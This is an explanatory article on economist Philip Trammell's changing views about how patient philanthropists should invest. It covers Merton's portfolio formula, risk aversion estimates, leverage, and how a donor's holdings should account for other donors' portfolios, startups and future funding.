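# Philip Trammell on how patient philanthropists should invest: risk, leverage and other donors' holdings

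## Why a patient donor might borrow to invest, and why Trammell changed his mind

Philip Trammell is an economist, formerly at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, who studies when philanthropists should spend their money. He is best known for arguing that many of them should invest it now and give it away much later, perhaps centuries later. His argument is about patient philanthropists, who do not value a good deed less merely because it happens later. Trammell has changed his mind about how these donors should invest. He used to favour aggressive portfolios, with everything in stocks and perhaps borrowed money invested as well. Since 2023 he has argued that donors should take only slightly more risk than ordinary savers do.

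### The case for waiting

Trammell argued that patient donors can benefit from other people's impatience in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast published that March. Most people would rather have a pleasure now than next year, and they care more about themselves than about their descendants, so a borrower has to pay them to wait. If helping someone gets 4% more expensive each year because people are growing richer, and people also discount next year's wellbeing by 2%, the interest rate will be about 6%. A donor who does not discount future wellbeing still earns the full 6% a year, while the price of doing good grows by only 4%, so after a century her money can do nearly seven times as much good as it could at the start. Trammell gives the example of land, where a hundred-year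 lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the same land outright, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concluded that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he modelled patient and impatient donors who fund the same public good. In the simplest settings, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later.

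Bouchard (2025) disputes this in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagining poor recipients who put a donation into an index fund themselves and earn the same compound returns. Trammell assumes that most people would not do so, because they are impatient too. Bouchard and Trammell therefore disagree about whether a donor may set aside recipients' preference for spending sooner in order to help people who come later. That question is about when to give, and a donor who decides to wait still has to choose a portfolio.

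### Stocks, bonds and Merton's formula

A stock is a share in a company, and its price can fall by half. A bond is a loan that pays a set rate of interest, so it is much safer and earns less. The extra return that investors expect from stocks is the equity premium. Under an old rule of thumb, people saving for their own future should hold 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Leverage means borrowing to invest more than one's own money. For example, an investor with $100 borrows another $100 and puts $200 into stocks. If stocks rise by 10%, she gains $20 minus the interest on her loan, and if they fall by 10%, she loses $20 plus the interest.

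Large charitable institutions do not do this. Harvard's endowment held about 70% stocks and 30% bonds until the late 1990s, and its managers moved into more exotic assets only once they concluded that they could do so without more risk. Yale's history is similar. Judging by the investment reports Trammell looked at, big American foundations seem to hold around 70% in public and private equity, 10% in cash and bonds, and 20% in alternative investments that behave like a mixture of the other two.

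Whether a donor should copy them depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, written η. At η = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same however rich she is. At η = 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling her wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. At η = 2, doubling her wealth cuts it to a quarter.

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out what an investor with a constant η should do if she can choose between one safe asset and one risky one. The share of her wealth that belongs in the risky asset is

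π = (μ − r) / (ησ²)

where

- π is the share of wealth in stocks, with anything above 100% meaning that she borrows;
- μ is the expected yearly return on stocks;
- r is the yearly return on the safe asset, which is also the rate at which she can borrow;
- σ is the volatility of stocks, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return;
- η is her relative risk aversion.

Moving a little more money into stocks always adds the same expected return, μ − r, but the harm from the added risk, ησ²π, grows with how much she already has in stocks. She should keep moving money into stocks until the two are equal, which gives the formula.

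Trammell's rough figures are 1% for r, 6% for μ and 14% for σ. The premium is therefore 0.05 and σ² is 0.0196, so π is about 2.55/η.

| η | Value of an extra dollar once wealth has doubled | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 255% |
| 2 | 25 cents | 128% |
| 2.55 | 17 cents | 100% |
| 3.64 | 8 cents | 70% |
| 4.25 | 5 cents | 60% |

Borrowing therefore makes sense only for a donor whose η is below about 2.55. A donor with logarithmic utility and $100 should borrow $155 and hold $255 of stocks, a very aggressive position for any endowment.

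The 255% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If volatility is 18% instead of 14%, it drops to 154%. If volatility stays at 14% but the donor pays 3% on her loan instead of 1%, it drops to 153%. Getting η wrong is even worse. If a donor's true η is 4.25 and she holds 255% in stocks, Merton's model implies that she would be as well off with a certain loss of about 13% a year.

### Whether a long horizon justifies more risk

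In the podcast, Trammell suggested that patience, which has played no part so far, might help a donor beat the market's average return. He said that someone investing for a long time can tolerate volatility and so buy "highly leveraged assets". Robert Wiblin, one of the hosts, agreed that such a donor can ride out the highs and lows.

This is wrong in Merton's model, where neither the investor's horizon nor her discount rate appears in the formula for π. (Her discount rate does affect how fast she should spend.) They don't affect π because she faces the same choice every year, only with more or less money, and with a constant η the amount of money does not change her answer.

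The final value of a donor's investments becomes less predictable the longer she holds them, even though good and bad years cancel out enough to make her average yearly return more predictable. On Trammell's figures, a donor who keeps everything in stocks for a century has an even chance of multiplying her money by more than about 150. One standard deviation of bad luck leaves her with about 37 times her original sum, and one standard deviation of good luck with about 610 times.

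Merton made assumptions that don't hold in real markets. In *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, the investment writer Michael Dickens (2022) examined whether patience should affect how a donor invests once those assumptions are dropped. He concluded that it shouldn't, with two small exceptions.

One is mean reversion. Merton assumed that each year's return is independent of the last, but stocks that have risen for three years or more show a slight tendency to fall back, and stocks that have fallen tend to recover. This makes stocks a little safer over long periods, which gives a donor with η above 1 a reason to borrow more the less she discounts the future. The effect reverses if η is below 1 and disappears if it is exactly 1. Using American returns from 1872 to 2015, Dickens found that an investor who doesn't discount the future would want at most 4 percentage points more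 leverage than one who discounts it at 3% a year (1.78:1 against 1.74:1). He calls the difference a rounding error. It shrinks further once he accounts for uncertainty about the average future return, which also compounds over time.

The other exception is illiquid assets, which an owner cannot sell quickly. A donor who spends slowly can afford to lock money away, so she should want more of these assets if they pay extra for the inconvenience. Using a simple model, Dickens found that she would hold 1 to 5 percentage points more in private equity, meaning stakes in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. However, such assets may not pay extra for being illiquid. American private equity has historically beaten public stocks by about 3% a year, but a leveraged portfolio of small, cheap public companies would have done as well.

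Financial advisers tell young people to take more risk because they have future wages. Dickens gives the example of Bob, who has $100,000 in savings, all of it in stocks, and expects to earn another $900,000 before he retires. Counting his future pay, Bob has only 10% of his wealth in stocks, so he is taking far less risk than a retiree with $1 million split evenly between stocks and bonds. The advice is sound, but it depends on future income rather than a long horizon, so it applies to a donor only if her cause can expect future funding as dependable as a salary.

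### A century of uncertain returns

Trammell made another argument in the podcast that seems to favour risk. Suppose a donor's investments have an even chance of returning nothing for a very long time or returning 10% a year. Trammell said that this is much better than a guaranteed 5% a year, because compounding puts most of the value in the optimistic case.

Over 100 years, an even chance of earning either 10% a year or nothing for the whole period looks far better than a certain 5% a year. Money grows about 13,800-fold at 10%, so the gamble's expected multiple is about 6,900. That is more than 50 times the multiple of about 131 from a certain 5%.

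That comparison counts dollars, but a donor cares about the good the dollars do. For a donor with logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth only as much as a guarantee of multiplying her money by about 117, which is less than the certain 5% would give her, so she should take the 5%. For a donor with η = 2, the gamble is worth no more than a guarantee of doubling her money over the century, because the possibility of no growth dominates the calculation. The gamble beats the certain 5% only for donors whose η is below about 0.99.

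Howie Lempel, the other host, objected that in the scenarios where investment returns are high and nobody has seized the money, the donor also has "tons of resources", so each dollar may matter less. Trammell answered that his model already included diminishing returns, and that the same argument from uncertainty applies to them. If a donor doesn't know whether the value of extra money falls steeply or gently, most of the expected value lies in the case where it falls gently. He granted that most efforts will face some diminishing returns, and took this as a reason to spread money across strategies.

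His reply works only if the cause ends up richer than it is now. Suppose an extra dollar for the cause does 1 unit of good today. If funding grows a hundredfold, an extra dollar will do 0.1 units of good if η is 0.5 and 0.0001 if η is 2, so the donor should plan for the lower η. If funding instead falls to a hundredth of its present level, an extra dollar will do 10 units of good if η is 0.5 and 10,000 if η is 2. The higher η then matters most, and a donor who took large risks will have lost her money just when the cause needed it. Trammell came to accept this, and now thinks the argument from uncertainty can support taking either more risk or less.

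### The change of view

Trammell once defended roughly logarithmic utility (η close to 1) for patient donors in particular, in section 4.3, "Patient finance", of an early version of his paper *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World*. On the figures above, that means 255% in stocks.

In 2023, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, Trammell published an essay against much financial risk tolerance, in which he rejected his earlier reasons for using logarithmic utility. He now took the portfolios that people and foundations actually hold as his default and asked what would justify a donor in departing from them, instead of picking a value of η and calculating a portfolio from Merton's formula.

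There is an obvious objection to this default, which is that ordinary investors may simply be too timid. Economists know the difficulty as the equity premium puzzle. In Merton's model, holding 60% in stocks makes sense only if η is about 4.25. But the model also links η to how much people save, and if they spend about 1.6% of their wealth a year, as Trammell estimates, the natural solution is an η of about 1.1. Someone with that η should have nearly 230% in stocks. If the saving figure reveals what people really want, then donors should ignore the 60/40 rule and borrow. (The 1.6% is itself a product of the model, in which all income comes from investments. Real people live mostly on wages.)

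Trammell responds that the model leaves out good reasons for caution, most of which also apply to charities. Stock prices crash suddenly more often than they rise suddenly, whereas Merton assumed that they move smoothly enough for an investor to adjust as she goes. A donor with 255% of her wealth in stocks loses everything if the market drops by 39% before she can sell. Cuts in spending are also disruptive in themselves, because a charity that loses its funding has to move to a smaller office and its staff have to find other jobs. People may also mind falling behind their peers, and a philanthropist who cares about influence may mind it even more.

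His last explanation is that people may save heavily because they expect future products that they will want at least a little of, yet hold bonds because missing out altogether would be so bad. Promising charitable projects that don't exist yet could affect a donor in the same way. Trammell calculated that the puzzle disappears if the range of products grows by just 0.5% a year. This shows only that a cautious portfolio can be rational, and he doesn't think new products are the main explanation. He concludes that the puzzle as a whole gives donors little reason to take either more or less risk than other people.

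The default therefore holds unless there is some other reason to depart from it, and Trammell found reasons on both sides. A donor who is free to choose among causes can move to the next one as the first becomes well funded, so the value of each extra dollar she gives falls more slowly, which favours taking more risk. But the amount her causes will receive from other people is already uncertain, and risky investments would add to that uncertainty.

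His central guess, with "wide uncertainty", is that philanthropists should take about as much risk as foundations do, which he describes as only slightly more than individuals take for themselves. He offers no target percentage. He did not try to combine the arguments formally, because so many of the numbers "would be made up". A foundation's 70% in equity corresponds to an η of about 3.6 in Merton's formula, whereas he had once defended a value of roughly 1.

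## How quickly extra charitable money loses value

A donor who looks only at her own giving will use far too low a value of η in Merton's formula. Suppose she gives $1 million of the $1 billion that goes to a cause. If she doubles her gift, the cause's budget grows by 0.1%, and her second million does almost as much good as her first. Extra money therefore seems to lose almost no value, which suggests that she should borrow as much as she can to invest.

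Trammell argues that η should describe the philanthropic utility function, which gives the good achieved by all the resources that go to a goal, whoever supplies them. These include other donors' grants, government spending, and what poor people spend on their own food and medicine. A market crash affects many of these sources at once. If the cause's other funders own the same stocks as she does, a crash that halves her million also halves their money. At η = 2, an extra dollar then becomes four times as valuable, but she has fewer dollars to give. If everyone else's money stayed fixed, her η would look like 0.002 (her 0.1% share times 2). The right figure gets closer to 2 the more closely other people's money follows the market.

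### Three arguments for logarithmic utility

People who advise donors to borrow have often assumed that η = 1. Trammell found three arguments for this assumption and rejected all of them.

The oldest argument comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In 1956 he showed that a gambler who bets as if η were 1 will almost certainly end up richer in the long run than one who follows a different rule. Trammell calls this a red herring, because a donor wants to do as much good as she can on average, and a rule that usually makes her richer can still do badly by that measure.

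For a donor whose true η is 2, Merton's formula puts 128% of her wealth in stocks, while Kelly's rule puts in 255%. On Trammell's figures for returns, Kelly's rule leaves her with more money than Merton's formula after a century about 81% of the time. Its median result is about 1,600 times her original sum, against 325 times for Merton's. But a one-in-a-hundred bad outcome leaves her with 40% of her original sum under Kelly's rule and five times it under Merton's formula. Bad outcomes weigh so heavily at η = 2 that Kelly's portfolio is worth no more to her than holding only bonds for the whole century. The economist Paul Samuelson raised this objection many times and wrote it up in 1979.

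The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2014 that research has roughly logarithmic returns. A funder who doesn't know how hard a set of problems is might think each one as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending would then solve the same additional fraction of the problems, so the number solved would grow with the logarithm of spending. Trammell replies that this assumes the conclusion, because the result is logarithmic only if the funder spreads her uncertainty evenly over powers of ten, and she could have spread it evenly over some other scale. Even if she is right about the research, the good it does is logarithmic in money only if the hundredth solution is worth as much as the first.

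Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that a donor's long-run influence depends on the share of the world's wealth she controls, so she should maximise her expected share. If the world becomes twice as rich, each of her dollars is half as large a share of its wealth, which matches η = 1. Trammell agrees that such a donor should invest roughly as if she had logarithmic utility. He doesn't accept that doubling her share doubles her influence, because people who want different things can trade.

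In Trammell's example, two parties will decide the future of the universe. One wants to fill it with simulated bliss, and the other is an eccentric billionaire who wants monuments to himself. They could divide the universe in proportion to their wealth, but both would do better by filling all of it with simulations of the billionaire experiencing bliss. He models this with a standard rule from bargaining theory, under which the parties choose the compromise that maximises the product of their gains. In his model, a party with 20% of the wealth gets about 42% of what it would get by owning everything. Doubling its share to 40% raises that to about 63%, an increase of only about half.

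Trammell sees no good reason to start from η = 1 and prefers to start from ordinary people's attitudes to risk. A donor who wants to provide for a destitute but otherwise typical household should take about as much risk as that household would take for itself. Most published estimates of individuals' η are well above 1. When Elminejad and colleagues reviewed these estimates in 2022, they found that journals had favoured high ones. After they corrected for this, one group of estimates centred on 1, but the group that Trammell considers more relevant stayed well above it. He calls his case for this baseline very weak, and claims only that it is stronger than the case for logarithmic utility.

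Trammell doesn't think η falls below 1 just because donors might seem able to take more risk than households. A person who loses everything may starve, while a cause that loses its donors' money only goes without some helpful extra funding. But people in rich countries who lose everything usually fall back on social assistance, so their losses have a floor too. And if the world's stock markets were worthless in 30 years, other funding would probably have disappeared as well and more people would be starving, so the donor's money would matter more than it does today.

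### Estimates for global health

Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger published a much lower figure in November 2021, for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They modelled the health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends with an η of 0.375, which means that doubling the funding lowers the value of the last dollar by 23%. With that η, Merton's formula gives a stock allocation of 680% of a donor's wealth. They fitted the number to GiveWell's projections, which they were too unsure of to defend independently, and used it to decide how fast to spend rather than how to invest.

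Trammell thinks 0.375 is probably much too low for choosing a portfolio. It measures how fast an extra dollar loses value when GiveWell's donors spend more and nothing else changes. An investor needs to know how much more valuable a dollar becomes when markets are down, other funders have cut back and poor families have less to eat.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave a reason that supports Trammell's view. Other donors already pay for many of GiveWell's best opportunities, so Open Philanthropy's money goes where the value of an extra dollar falls slowly as spending rises. In a crash that hit every donor, some of those better opportunities would lose their funding, and an extra dollar could then do much more good.

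Favaloro defended the estimate in a comment on Trammell's essay. He thought it very unlikely that allowing for other people's spending would lift η above 1, because little of that spending rises and falls with the market from year to year. He granted that the adjustment could matter for money that a donor means to spend many decades from now, and patient philanthropists plan to spend that late. Despite his lower η, he didn't recommend heavy borrowing, because he doesn't trust such models to set the level of risk.

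Dickens had tried in 2020 to count effective spending on global poverty from every source. He compared the best programmes with simply handing cash to very poor people, and asked how far funding would have to grow before the programmes were no better than cash. If η is constant, then

η = ln k / ln((S + R)/S)

where

- k is how many times more good the best programmes do per dollar than cash;
- S is the money that such programmes have already absorbed;
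- R is the further money they could absorb before they were no better than cash.

Dickens set k at 10. With S at $1 trillion and R at $100 billion, η is 24, which he found highly implausible. Raising R to $1 trillion lowers η to 3.3, and if donors have captured less than a tenth of the opportunities, it is about 1. Trammell reports this as an estimate that η is at least 1 and perhaps over 3. But Dickens made up the inputs to see what they would imply, so the range reflects his assumptions more than any measurement.

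GiveWell's recent growth allows a rough check on the figure of 0.375. GiveWell funds a programme only if it does at least a set multiple of the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day (GiveWell, 2025). According to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell lowered that multiple from 8 to 6 in a year when it expected its grants to grow from $418 million to about $1 billion. If nothing else had changed, η would be about 0.33. However, GiveWell's research team also grew from 38 people to 79 over two years and found more programmes worth funding, and cuts in foreign aid left new gaps to fill. Both changes would have limited the fall in the multiple, so the true η is probably higher.

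Coefficient Giving's record is harder to interpret. The organisation requires each dollar it spends on global health and wellbeing to do at least as much good as some larger sum given to a person who earns $50,000 a year. That sum was about $1,150 in July 2022. The organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, raised it to just over $2,000 in 2023, after its assets had fallen by about a third. Taken alone, that would imply an η of about 1.4. Its largest funder's assets then grew by roughly 50% in two years, yet it lowered the requirement only slightly, from about $2,100 to $2,000 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025), which would imply an η of about 0.1. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because the organisation was finding new causes throughout and also changed how it divided its money.

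In July 2026 it halved the requirement to about $1,000. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the change mainly to an expected rise in future giving, much of which depends on the prices of "extremely volatile assets". This fits Trammell's view that an extra charitable dollar does less good when donors' investments have boomed.

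Estimates this far apart leave a donor unsure of η, and Trammell worked out how that might affect her portfolio. He takes a case where the equity premium divided by the variance is 1, so a donor who knows her η is 2 puts half her money in stocks. If she thinks η is equally likely to be 1 or 3, he averages the portfolios for those two values (100% and 33% in stocks) and gets two-thirds. But she could just as well be unsure about 1/η. If she thinks 1/η is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the same averaging gives the portfolio she would hold if she knew 1/η was 2, so the uncertainty has no effect. It also has no effect if an extra dollar today is worth the same to her whether η is 1 or 3, because she should then average the two values of η instead of the two portfolios.

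### Choosing among many causes

Trammell finds cause variety the most convincing argument for more risk. A donor can move on to another cause when the first one becomes well funded. Suppose extra money loses value at the same rate η within every cause. The donor starts with the least funded cause. Once its funding matches that of the next least funded, she funds both, and so on, so all the causes she supports end up with the same amount of money. A larger budget raises that amount but also brings in more causes, so the amount rises more slowly than the budget.

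If existing funding rises along the line as a power α of a cause's position, the donor's overall curvature is

η × α/(1 + α)

When α = 1, funding rises in a straight line and her curvature is half of η. Quadrupling her budget then doubles both the number of causes she supports and the funding of each. If η is 2, the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter, compared with a sixteenth if she funded a single cause. Curvature can be even lower for a donor who helps the poorest people in a region. Incomes tend to follow a bell curve, so the number of people she could help rises quickly as she moves up from the bottom, which corresponds to an α below 1.

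Trammell didn't calculate the portfolio this implies. If ordinary savers' 60% in stocks reflects an η of 4.25, then by Merton's formula, halving η to about 2.1 would raise the share in stocks to 120%. Cause variety alone could therefore justify some borrowing, which is more risk than Trammell recommends after weighing his other arguments.

One limitation of the model is that it holds everyone else's funding fixed. If a boom doubled the existing funding of every cause along with the donor's budget, she would support the same causes as before, each with twice as much money. An extra dollar would then lose value just as fast as it does within a single cause. Cause variety therefore lowers η by the full amount only if other people's spending doesn't follow the market.

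A commenter named Simon thought Trammell had still understated the point. He argued that extra money must lose value more slowly for a donor than for any individual, because a donor can always help one more person. He objected to the comparison with a destitute household because donors try to help as many households as they can, not a fixed number. Dickens had made a similar argument about GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. The world's millionth-poorest person has almost as little as the poorest, so cash transfers should lose hardly any value for a donor with less than a few hundred billion dollars.

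Trammell replied that many causes have no good public estimate of η, and that it could be higher or lower than an individual's. He gave the example of a simple model of existential risk spending in which η has no upper limit. Simon found the model arbitrary, and said that not knowing η was no reason to think it could be anything.

Simon's argument works well for cash transfers in normal times, but less well for a cause such as preventing a single catastrophe, where there is no next recipient. In a slump that reaches the very poor, the donor can still find a next recipient, but she is poorer than before, so an extra dollar is worth more to her.

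Favaloro added that opportunities also vary within a single cause. Money for malaria goes first to the places where it does the most good and then to slightly less promising ones, so its value falls more slowly across the whole programme than it would in any one community. Trammell agreed that this variety could by itself change the conclusion, but he didn't think it clearly outweighed the reasons for caution, such as the unusually strong link between tech markets and the fortunes of the donors he was writing for.

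### The equity premium puzzle

The equity premium puzzle is the gap between the η of about 1.1 that people's saving implies and the 4.25 that their portfolios imply. The lower figure comes from Merton's rule for spending. An investor with no end date should spend this share of her wealth each year:

ν = [δ − (1 − η)(r + (μ − r)²/(2ησ²))] / η

Here δ is the rate at which she discounts future wellbeing, which Trammell sets at 1%. Two values of η, about 1.1 and about 9.5, fit spending of 1.6% of wealth a year, because a higher η has two opposing effects on saving. It gives people less reason to save if they expect to be richer later, but more reason if they fear bad luck. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who described the puzzle in 1985, judged very high values inconsistent with other evidence, and economists have usually ruled them out since then.

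In this model, though, saving is weak evidence about η. Every value of η between 1.1 and 9.5 implies spending between 1.6% and 2.6% of wealth a year, and 4.25 implies about 2.1%. Trammell got 1.6% by subtracting economic growth of 2% from the roughly 3.6% a year at which a 60/40 portfolio grows. If he had assumed growth of 1.5%, he would have got 2.1%, and his calculation would have shown no puzzle. Economists would still have faced one, because other estimates of how people trade present spending against future spending also point to a low η.

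If the gap is real, whether donors should copy savers depends on why savers hold so many bonds. One of Trammell's four explanations, the risk of sudden crashes, applies equally to donors because they own the same stocks.

The difficulty of adjusting to a lower income matters most to a donor who already supports charities. In 2023 Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million to $100 million a year, and it committed three years of funding at once, partly so that GiveWell could plan and the change would be gradual. A patient philanthropist who won't give anything for decades has no grantees to disrupt, so this difficulty gives her much less reason to hold bonds.

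Worry about falling behind other people makes an investor cautious only if rising from the bottom to the middle is worth more to her than rising from the middle to the top. This may well be true of a donor who wants influence, since the most valuable bargains tend to come first. But she has no reason to mind when donors who share her goals get richer than she is, because their money supports those goals too. The worry can therefore explain her caution only when she is comparing herself with people who have different goals.

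In Trammell's model of new products, a range that grows by n a year lowers the share of wealth that people should spend by n. That is how growth of 0.5% removes the puzzle: with η at 4.25, it brings spending down from 2.1% to 1.6%. (His appendix gives the spending rate as 0.16 at this point, a slip for 0.016.)

New projects can have the same effect on donors. Coefficient Giving says its newer programmes, including funds for economic growth and reducing lead exposure, kept its standards high as its budget grew. If such projects gain most from their first grants, a donor should save for them and keep enough in bonds to make those grants even after a crash.

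## Whether to hold different assets from other donors

The philanthropic utility function determines how much risk is right for a cause's total funding. A single donor controls only part of that funding, so her best portfolio may differ from the best one for the cause as a whole.

### Small donors and shared risk

Most donors supply only a small share of their cause's money. In 2020 Dickens gave an example of why such donors might seem free to ignore risk. In it, a donor whose cause has $1 billion and logarithmic utility chooses between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of $2 million or nothing. Dickens guesses that most people choosing for themselves would take a guaranteed $50,000 to $300,000 over the gamble. The donor should accept no less than about $999,500, almost the gamble's expected value of $1 million, because even a win would add only 0.2% to the cause's budget.

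This assumes that the cause still has its $1 billion whether she wins or loses. Trammell asks what happens when everyone's money rises and falls together. He imagines a billionaire who is saving for himself, wants 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and divides his $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold 60% in stocks, the last one should too. If every manager decided that $1 million was too small to matter and put it all in stocks, the billionaire would end up with no bonds.

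Shared risk can change which asset is better for a donor. Suppose η is 1, and the cause's other funders have put everything into one asset that is equally likely to double or halve, for an expected gain of 25%. If it doubles, the cause will have twice as much money and an extra dollar will do half as much good as it does today. If it halves, an extra dollar will do twice as much good. A dollar that the donor puts into the same asset becomes either $2 that do half as much good each or 50 cents that do twice as much good per dollar, so she gains nothing in either case. A dollar kept in cash does half as much good in one case and twice as much in the other, an average of 1.25 times as much as today. Cash is therefore 25% better for her, even though it earns nothing. If the other funders' wealth were unrelated to the asset's return, the asset would be 25% better than cash, and she should put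 everything into it.

Trammell accepts that a donor who provides a small share of her cause's money should take a risk that other donors don't share. Suppose she can bet on a coin flip, either losing her stake or winning slightly more than it. She should bet everything, whereas a person saving for himself, or a donor who provides most of her cause's money, should bet only a small part of their wealth. Such offers are rare, though, because most donors buy the same stocks and bonds.

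His rule for everyone else is to decide what the collective portfolio should be, find out what it is, and invest to close the gap. Suppose a cause's donors have $1 billion in total, with 75% of it in stocks, and a donor with $1 million thinks 60% would be right. Her whole fortune is less than 1% of the $150 million gap, so she should hold no stocks at all. On Trammell's figures for returns, each dollar she moves from stocks to bonds is worth about 1.25% a year to the cause after allowing for risk. That benefit shrinks as the gap closes, and once the collective portfolio is right, it hardly matters what one small donor holds.

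If other donors are too cautious, then by the same rule she should take as much risk as she can, as Christiano had pointed out in 2013. Trammell thinks supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, may instead favor too much risk. If their collective portfolio should be even slightly safer than they recommend in their writing, he argues, a small donor among them should invest "as cautiously as possible". That follows only if they invest as they recommend, and the evidence on whether they do is poor. Dickens listed their actual holdings among his open questions, and he didn't know how Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, invested its money.

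The rule also takes other donors' portfolios as fixed, but Trammell notes that they may respond. If a large foundation wants the cause to have 75% in stocks and sees small donors moving into bonds, it can sell its own bonds and buy stocks until the total is back to 75%. Two donors with different targets could keep offsetting each other until one held only bonds and the other had borrowed all she could to buy stocks. Trammell knows of no thorough analysis of this contest. Dickens suggested that donors try to agree. If Alice buys American stocks and Bob, who shares her goals, bets the same amount against them, their positions cancel out and one of them must be making a mistake.

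### Startups and the losses of 2022

Trammell thinks startups are the most important private bets open to small donors. A founder usually can't sell most of her company, because buyers would suspect that she knows something bad about it or that she would stop working hard after the sale. This leaves her with a lot of idiosyncratic risk, so an ordinary founder will start a company only if its expected return is high enough to compensate. A small donor cares much less about this risk, so she should be more willing than most people to found or join a startup and to keep a large share of her wealth in it.

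Simon, the commenter who had disputed Trammell's view of how fast money loses value, objected that Trammell had confused founders with investors and hadn't explained why idiosyncratic risk should earn an extra return. For founders, the explanation is that their stakes are hard to sell. Simon's objection is stronger for outside investors, who can spread their money over many startups and so have no reason to expect the extra return.

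Startups also carry systematic risk, and Trammell believes they carry more than listed companies. They tend to boom when the stock market does well and are often the first to fail when it does badly. (Some studies find that the values of private companies move less than the market, but Dickens suggested to him that private equity firms may be misreporting those values.) A donor who founds a startup therefore adds market risk to the collective portfolio, and other donors should offset it.

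In Trammell's example, a cause's ideal portfolio would be 60% stocks and 40% bonds if those were the only choices. Some of its donors then become startup founders, and their startups rise or fall by 2% on average when the stock market rises or falls by 1%. If startups paid exactly twice the premium of stocks, a portfolio of 30% startups and 70% bonds would behave like the original one, and the donors could hold either. But startups should pay more than that, because founders also need a reward for idiosyncratic risk. This makes startups a better way than stocks to take the same market risk. The ideal portfolio therefore becomes somewhat more than 30% startups and the rest bonds, with donors who have no startup holding only bonds.

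If stocks pay a 5% premium, twice that is 10%. If startups pay 12% instead, and their idiosyncratic risks cancel out, the ideal share in startups under Merton's formula rises from 30% to 36%.

Founders may already hold far more than that. If startups make up 60% of a cause's wealth and everyone else holds bonds, the cause still has as much market risk as a portfolio with 120% in stocks. The other donors can reduce this risk further only by betting against stocks or buying assets that rise when the founders' companies fall. Trammell recommends the latter when a cause depends on a few companies, because their idiosyncratic risks don't cancel out.

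Effective altruism was in that position in 2022. FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Crypto prices also crashed that year, stock markets fell, and Meta and Asana, both co-founded by Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, lost most of their value. Trammell calls the year "more than bad luck", even leaving aside the fraud at FTX, because these assets tend to fall together. He adds that an endowment in safe bonds would have kept its value and could have done much more good once the other money had gone.

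Simon replied that the American government bond market lost about 13% that year. Long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so only cash or very short-term bonds would have protected a donor as Trammell describes.

### Dickens's case for borrowing

Dickens used much of the same reasoning in 2020 to reach a very different recommendation. He thought altruists should probably hold $2 to $3 of investments for every dollar they owned, and perhaps much more.

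He started with an η of about 1 for research, including work on existential risk, and close to 0 for cash transfers to the poor. Using a forecast that a globally diversified portfolio would return 4.5% a year after inflation, with a volatility of 12%, he calculated that at η = 1 a donor should hold 3.4 times her wealth in it. He then considered halving such figures, because markets crash suddenly, loans cost more than the safe rate, and future returns are uncertain. But he moved back towards more borrowing because he believed that most altruists took too little risk and expected some causes to receive much more money later.

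Dickens also wanted donors to buy assets that other altruists didn't own. His favourite was managed futures, which are funds that buy whatever has been rising in price and bet against whatever has been falling, across stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. A reconstruction of this strategy from 1880 to 2013 returned 11.2% a year before inflation. Dickens expected much less, about 4% after inflation, based on the record of a real fund since 1988. He thought altruists should perhaps put their entire charitable portfolios into such funds. Another option was to buy stocks outside the United States and bet against American ones, which he suspected philanthropists owned too many of.

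One reader doubted that such strategies could keep beating the market, since rich investors would adopt them if they could see the advantage. The reader also warned that a borrower who lost everything could damage effective altruism's reputation and discourage new donors. Dickens held a mix of his recommended strategy and a more conventional portfolio.

Trammell says he and Dickens basically agree about small donors. Both think a donor's portfolio should generally be about as risky as the collective portfolio should be, and that a small donor has reason to take more risk only when her returns are independent of other donors' returns. Dickens had also warned in 2020 that if Good Ventures held a large stake in Facebook, other donors should take particular care to diversify against it. Trammell's main addition is that when some donors follow the advice to found startups, the rest should become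 more cautious.

Dickens and Trammell disagree about whether the collective portfolio is too safe or too risky. A small donor following the same rule would borrow if Dickens is right and hold only bonds if Trammell is right. The advice to find uncorrelated assets applies in both cases. An asset that earns a good return and doesn't fall with other donors' holdings is hard to find, but it is useful whether the cause needs higher returns or lower risk.

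### Money that has not arrived yet

Dickens's argument that expected funding justifies borrowing applies lifecycle investing to causes. Lifecycle investing, which Barry Nalebuff and Ian Ayres popularised in a 2010 book, is the advice that young people can take more risk because they have steady wages to come. Similarly, if a cause's only funder has $10 million and expects others to bring the equivalent of $20 million later, she can treat the $20 million as cash and take three times as much risk with her own money. Dickens added that she might want less risk if the future funding was uncertain.

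Trammell agrees that outside income belongs in the calculation, but he doesn't think it resembles wages. Suppose a cause already has 3 units of money, 7 more are expected from outside, and the target is to have 60% of the total in stocks. The cause needs 6 units of stocks, or something that behaves like them. How to invest the 3 units depends on how closely the outside money follows the stock market.

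| How the 7 outside units behave | Units of stocks they replace | Units of stocks still needed | Share of the bank money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like bonds | 0 | 6 | 200% |
| Half like stocks | 3.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 60% like stocks | 4.2 | 1.8 | 60% |
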